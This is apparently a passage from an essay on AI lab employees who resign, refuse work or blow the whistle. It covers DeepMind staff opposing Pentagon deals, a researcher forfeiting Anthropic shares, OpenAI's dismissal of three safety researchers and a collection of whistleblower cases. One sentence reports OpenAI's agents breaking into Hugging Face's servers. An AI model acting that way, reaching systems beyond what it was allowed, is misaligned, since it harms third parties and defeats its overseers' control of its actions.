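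*Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that more DeepMind employees resigned in October. The best-documented case is Sofia Liguori, the engineer who defied DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism. She joined in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently through power grids. Although her work had nothing to do with weapons, she came to object to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli armed forces.

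Biddle reported that Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, by combining sick leave with vacation days. This let her avoid openly refusing anything, so she lost much less than she would have by giving an ultimatum. But it also put less pressure on Google, which could treat her absence as ordinary leave. She resigned about six months later, in a letter that urged colleagues to "stay human". Her unvested equity and other job prospects are not public. Google kept the contracts, though publicity about her case drew attention to the gag clause.

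### Leaving before the shares vest

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* that the company's shares start to vest after six months, so he left with none. The size of his grant is not public. At the rate in the earlier $2.4 million example, someone in his position could have collected $300,000 in shares by staying two more months. He would have reached six months in about November, when Anthropic went public.

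When Coxon left the industry, he held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and he still does. The value of that equity and his other job prospects are not public.

Axios noted that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably when their shares had already vested. Coxon argued that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Skeptics often dismiss warnings from AI companies as marketing, but that is harder to do when the person giving the warning has just given up his shares. His OpenAI equity could still gain from excitement about AI in general, but a post warning that the technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade was probably not meant to raise the value of his stock.

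He did not describe refusing any particular task. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he worried about what it might do under pressure from competitors. Reassigning him could not have addressed that concern. His announcement on X drew more than 115 million views, but Axios reported no response from Anthropic and no change in its policies.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

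Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. The company said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the company accused them of sharing confidential material with an outside AI safety organization, and Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

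The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident that July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

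OpenAI replied on October 9 that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and followed a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say exactly what the researchers had shared.

Outsiders can't determine which account is right. A company may reasonably restrict details of its infrastructure even from evaluators it has invited in, and an employee whose job is to inform those evaluators may reasonably believe he has permission to share them. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly in a less embarrassing case. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated similar breaches unrelated to safety.

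The law probably would not have protected the dismissed employees. Charlie Bullock, a co-author of *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, and said he would not judge the dismissals until more facts were known. Representative Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers and promised to send the company a demand for transparency.

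As far as is known, none of the three had refused an assignment. But they wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had weakened a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. If so, the case makes dismissal seem more likely to colleagues who are thinking of refusing work. For someone with Researcher B's exit cost of $1.3 million, a rise in the perceived chance of dismissal from 10% to 30% would increase the expected cost of objecting from $130,000 to $390,000. It is not publicly known how much equity the three lost or what jobs they could go to.

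In a similar earlier dispute, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarizes, he had sent the board a memo criticizing OpenAI's security, the supposed leak contained nothing confidential, and the company told him it would not have fired him without the memo. OpenAI later said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

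### The cases side by side

| Case | What they opposed | Did they stay? | What they stood to lose | Alternatives | Employer's answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Nine, Google, 2018 | Building an air gap for military customers | Apparently | Not public | Not public | Postponed the feature or reduced its scope | Helped set off the Maven protest |
| Maven protesters, Google, 2018 | Analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon | Most did | Not public | Not public | Let the contract lapse | Google banned weapons work until 2025 |
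| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Pentagon deal without binding limits | Until the deal was done | Not public | OpenAI contacted him; he declined | Did not evaluate his proposal | Some officials hesitated; Google still signed |
| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Military contracts | For about six months after the deal | A possible lawsuit; equity not public | Not public | Kept the contracts; said it doesn't enforce the gag clause | Publicity about the gag clause |
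| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Racing to build more powerful AI | No | All his Anthropic shares; amount not public | Not public; he kept OpenAI equity | Not public | Wide publicity |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | No known refusal; dispute over sharing information | No, dismissed | Their jobs; equity not public | Not public | Cited a breach of trust | A congressman promised to demand transparency |

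Immigration status is not public in any of these cases, so they can't show whether visas affect refusals. They are slightly more informative about equity. Coxon is the only person in the table whose vesting position is public, and his decision shows that an approaching vesting date does not keep everyone from leaving.

The employer changed a project only in the Google cases from 2018, when it had little to lose by doing so and many people objected. The refusal model predicts this pattern, but Google may simply have been more willing to listen that year.

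### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's 22 cases

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has published a larger collection of 22 cases, selected from more than 70 AI safety whistleblowing cases it reviewed. Six involve named people and 16 involve anonymous ones. AIWI relied on public sources such as news reports, congressional records and the whistleblowers' own accounts. It invited the named people to comment but did not contact the companies.

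Two of the six named people left over something they would not accept. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Jack Poulson resigned from Google over Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, after spending about a month seeking answers inside the company. The other four mainly raised or disclosed concerns:

- Frances Haugen released internal Facebook documents about harm from its products.
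- Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.
- Shane Jones complained about violent and sexual images from a Microsoft image generator.
- Timnit Gebru clashed with Google over research on the risks of AI. She says the company fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned.

All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and AIWI found some change at the company in every case. Three of the six founded organizations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company he or she criticized. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

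In every case AIWI featured, the company made changes, but this is probably due largely to how whistleblowers become well known. Someone who raised a concern, got nowhere and quietly left would seldom appear in the news coverage or congressional records that AIWI relied on. AIWI also wants to help insiders come forward, so it has a reason to feature cases in which speaking up made a difference. Some of the changes were also modest. For example, Microsoft updated some of the image generator's safety features but never withdrew it.

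The 16 anonymous cases all reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six involved OpenAI and five involved xAI. One of the 16 was a report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its main models from months to days. AIWI concluded that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, as one would expect if people fear losing their jobs. But reporters have also paid much more attention to AI labs recently, and that alone could produce more anonymous stories.

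Employees who leak information anonymously can still be identified. OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories containing leaked information with internal messages and documents to work out which employees had seen it. Someone who refuses a task has no anonymity at all.

### How many people stayed silent?

Case reports can't show how much job alternatives limit refusals, because they cover only people who acted and whose actions became known. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers, and two resign publicly from each over the work. The news coverage would look the same even if 18 others had objected but kept quiet at one lab and 398 at the other. Some objectors may also have refused successfully without anyone outside the lab finding out. If a manager quietly moves a researcher to another project, neither of them has much reason to tell a journalist.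 Even the Group of Nine's refusal became public only months later, through anonymous sources.

Turner's essay gives a rare, partial count of how participation fell as the risk rose. More than 125 people reacted with a heart to his first internal message about the Pentagon's demands, and about 250 signed the internal petition to Dean. Only 18 people from DeepMind signed the public court brief. When he published the essay in July, he knew of one other person who had resigned over the deal.

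The refusal model predicts a decline like this, but the decline could also have causes other than fear. Turner says the brief was organized at short notice, so many colleagues may never have heard about it. People can also oppose a contract without thinking it bad enough to resign over.

Petitions are just as hard to compare. The letter to Pichai had more than 580 signatures, including over 20 from directors and vice presidents, when The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported on it. That is about 0.3% of a workforce of roughly 190,000, compared with 5% for the Maven petition. Google had dismissed protesters between the two petitions, which may have frightened employees. But the Maven petition circulated for much longer, and many employees may have become more willing to work with the armed forces since 2018.

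### Other reasons for staying

Many people stay because they think they can do more good inside. The most prominent example is Hassabis, who tried to give DeepMind a legal structure partly independent of Google. Google refused. He later told a biographer that he had decided to build trust with the company instead, because someone "at the table" can help decide safety questions when they arise.

Turner replies that having this seat achieved nothing when it mattered, since the Pentagon contract contains no binding limits. But he also mentions that in February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. It did so after an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. People inside the company could evidently still stop some projects, but they had less chance of stopping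 a contract that did not specify how the military would use the models.

Attachment to colleagues and to the work also matters. In their petition to Dean, the signers said they loved working at Google and wanted to be proud of their work. Liguori called DeepMind a "dream company" that had attracted her because she could work alongside scientists from other fields. Turner suspects that social bonds and a self-image tied to the company affect executives' judgment as much as equity does. Hirschman called this kind of attachment loyalty, and thought it could keep people arguing inside an organization when they might otherwise leave.

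Some also believe that a rival would do worse. Coxon said Anthropic sometimes seemed to fear OpenAI and China too much, which helped people justify pressing ahead. A researcher who shares this fear may think slowing her own lab would make the world more dangerous. She would then have little moral objection to complying, even if she could easily find another job.

Banning noncompetes or changing vesting terms would have little effect on these motives. A researcher who values her influence would lose it by leaving, even if a rival matched her pay and sponsored her visa.

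The hope of influence also affects when people leave. Turner thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed. Mayrhofer, Liguori and Kalinowski likewise resigned after their employers made the deals they opposed, when threatening to leave could no longer prevent those deals. Coxon, by contrast, left over compromises he had not yet seen Anthropic make.
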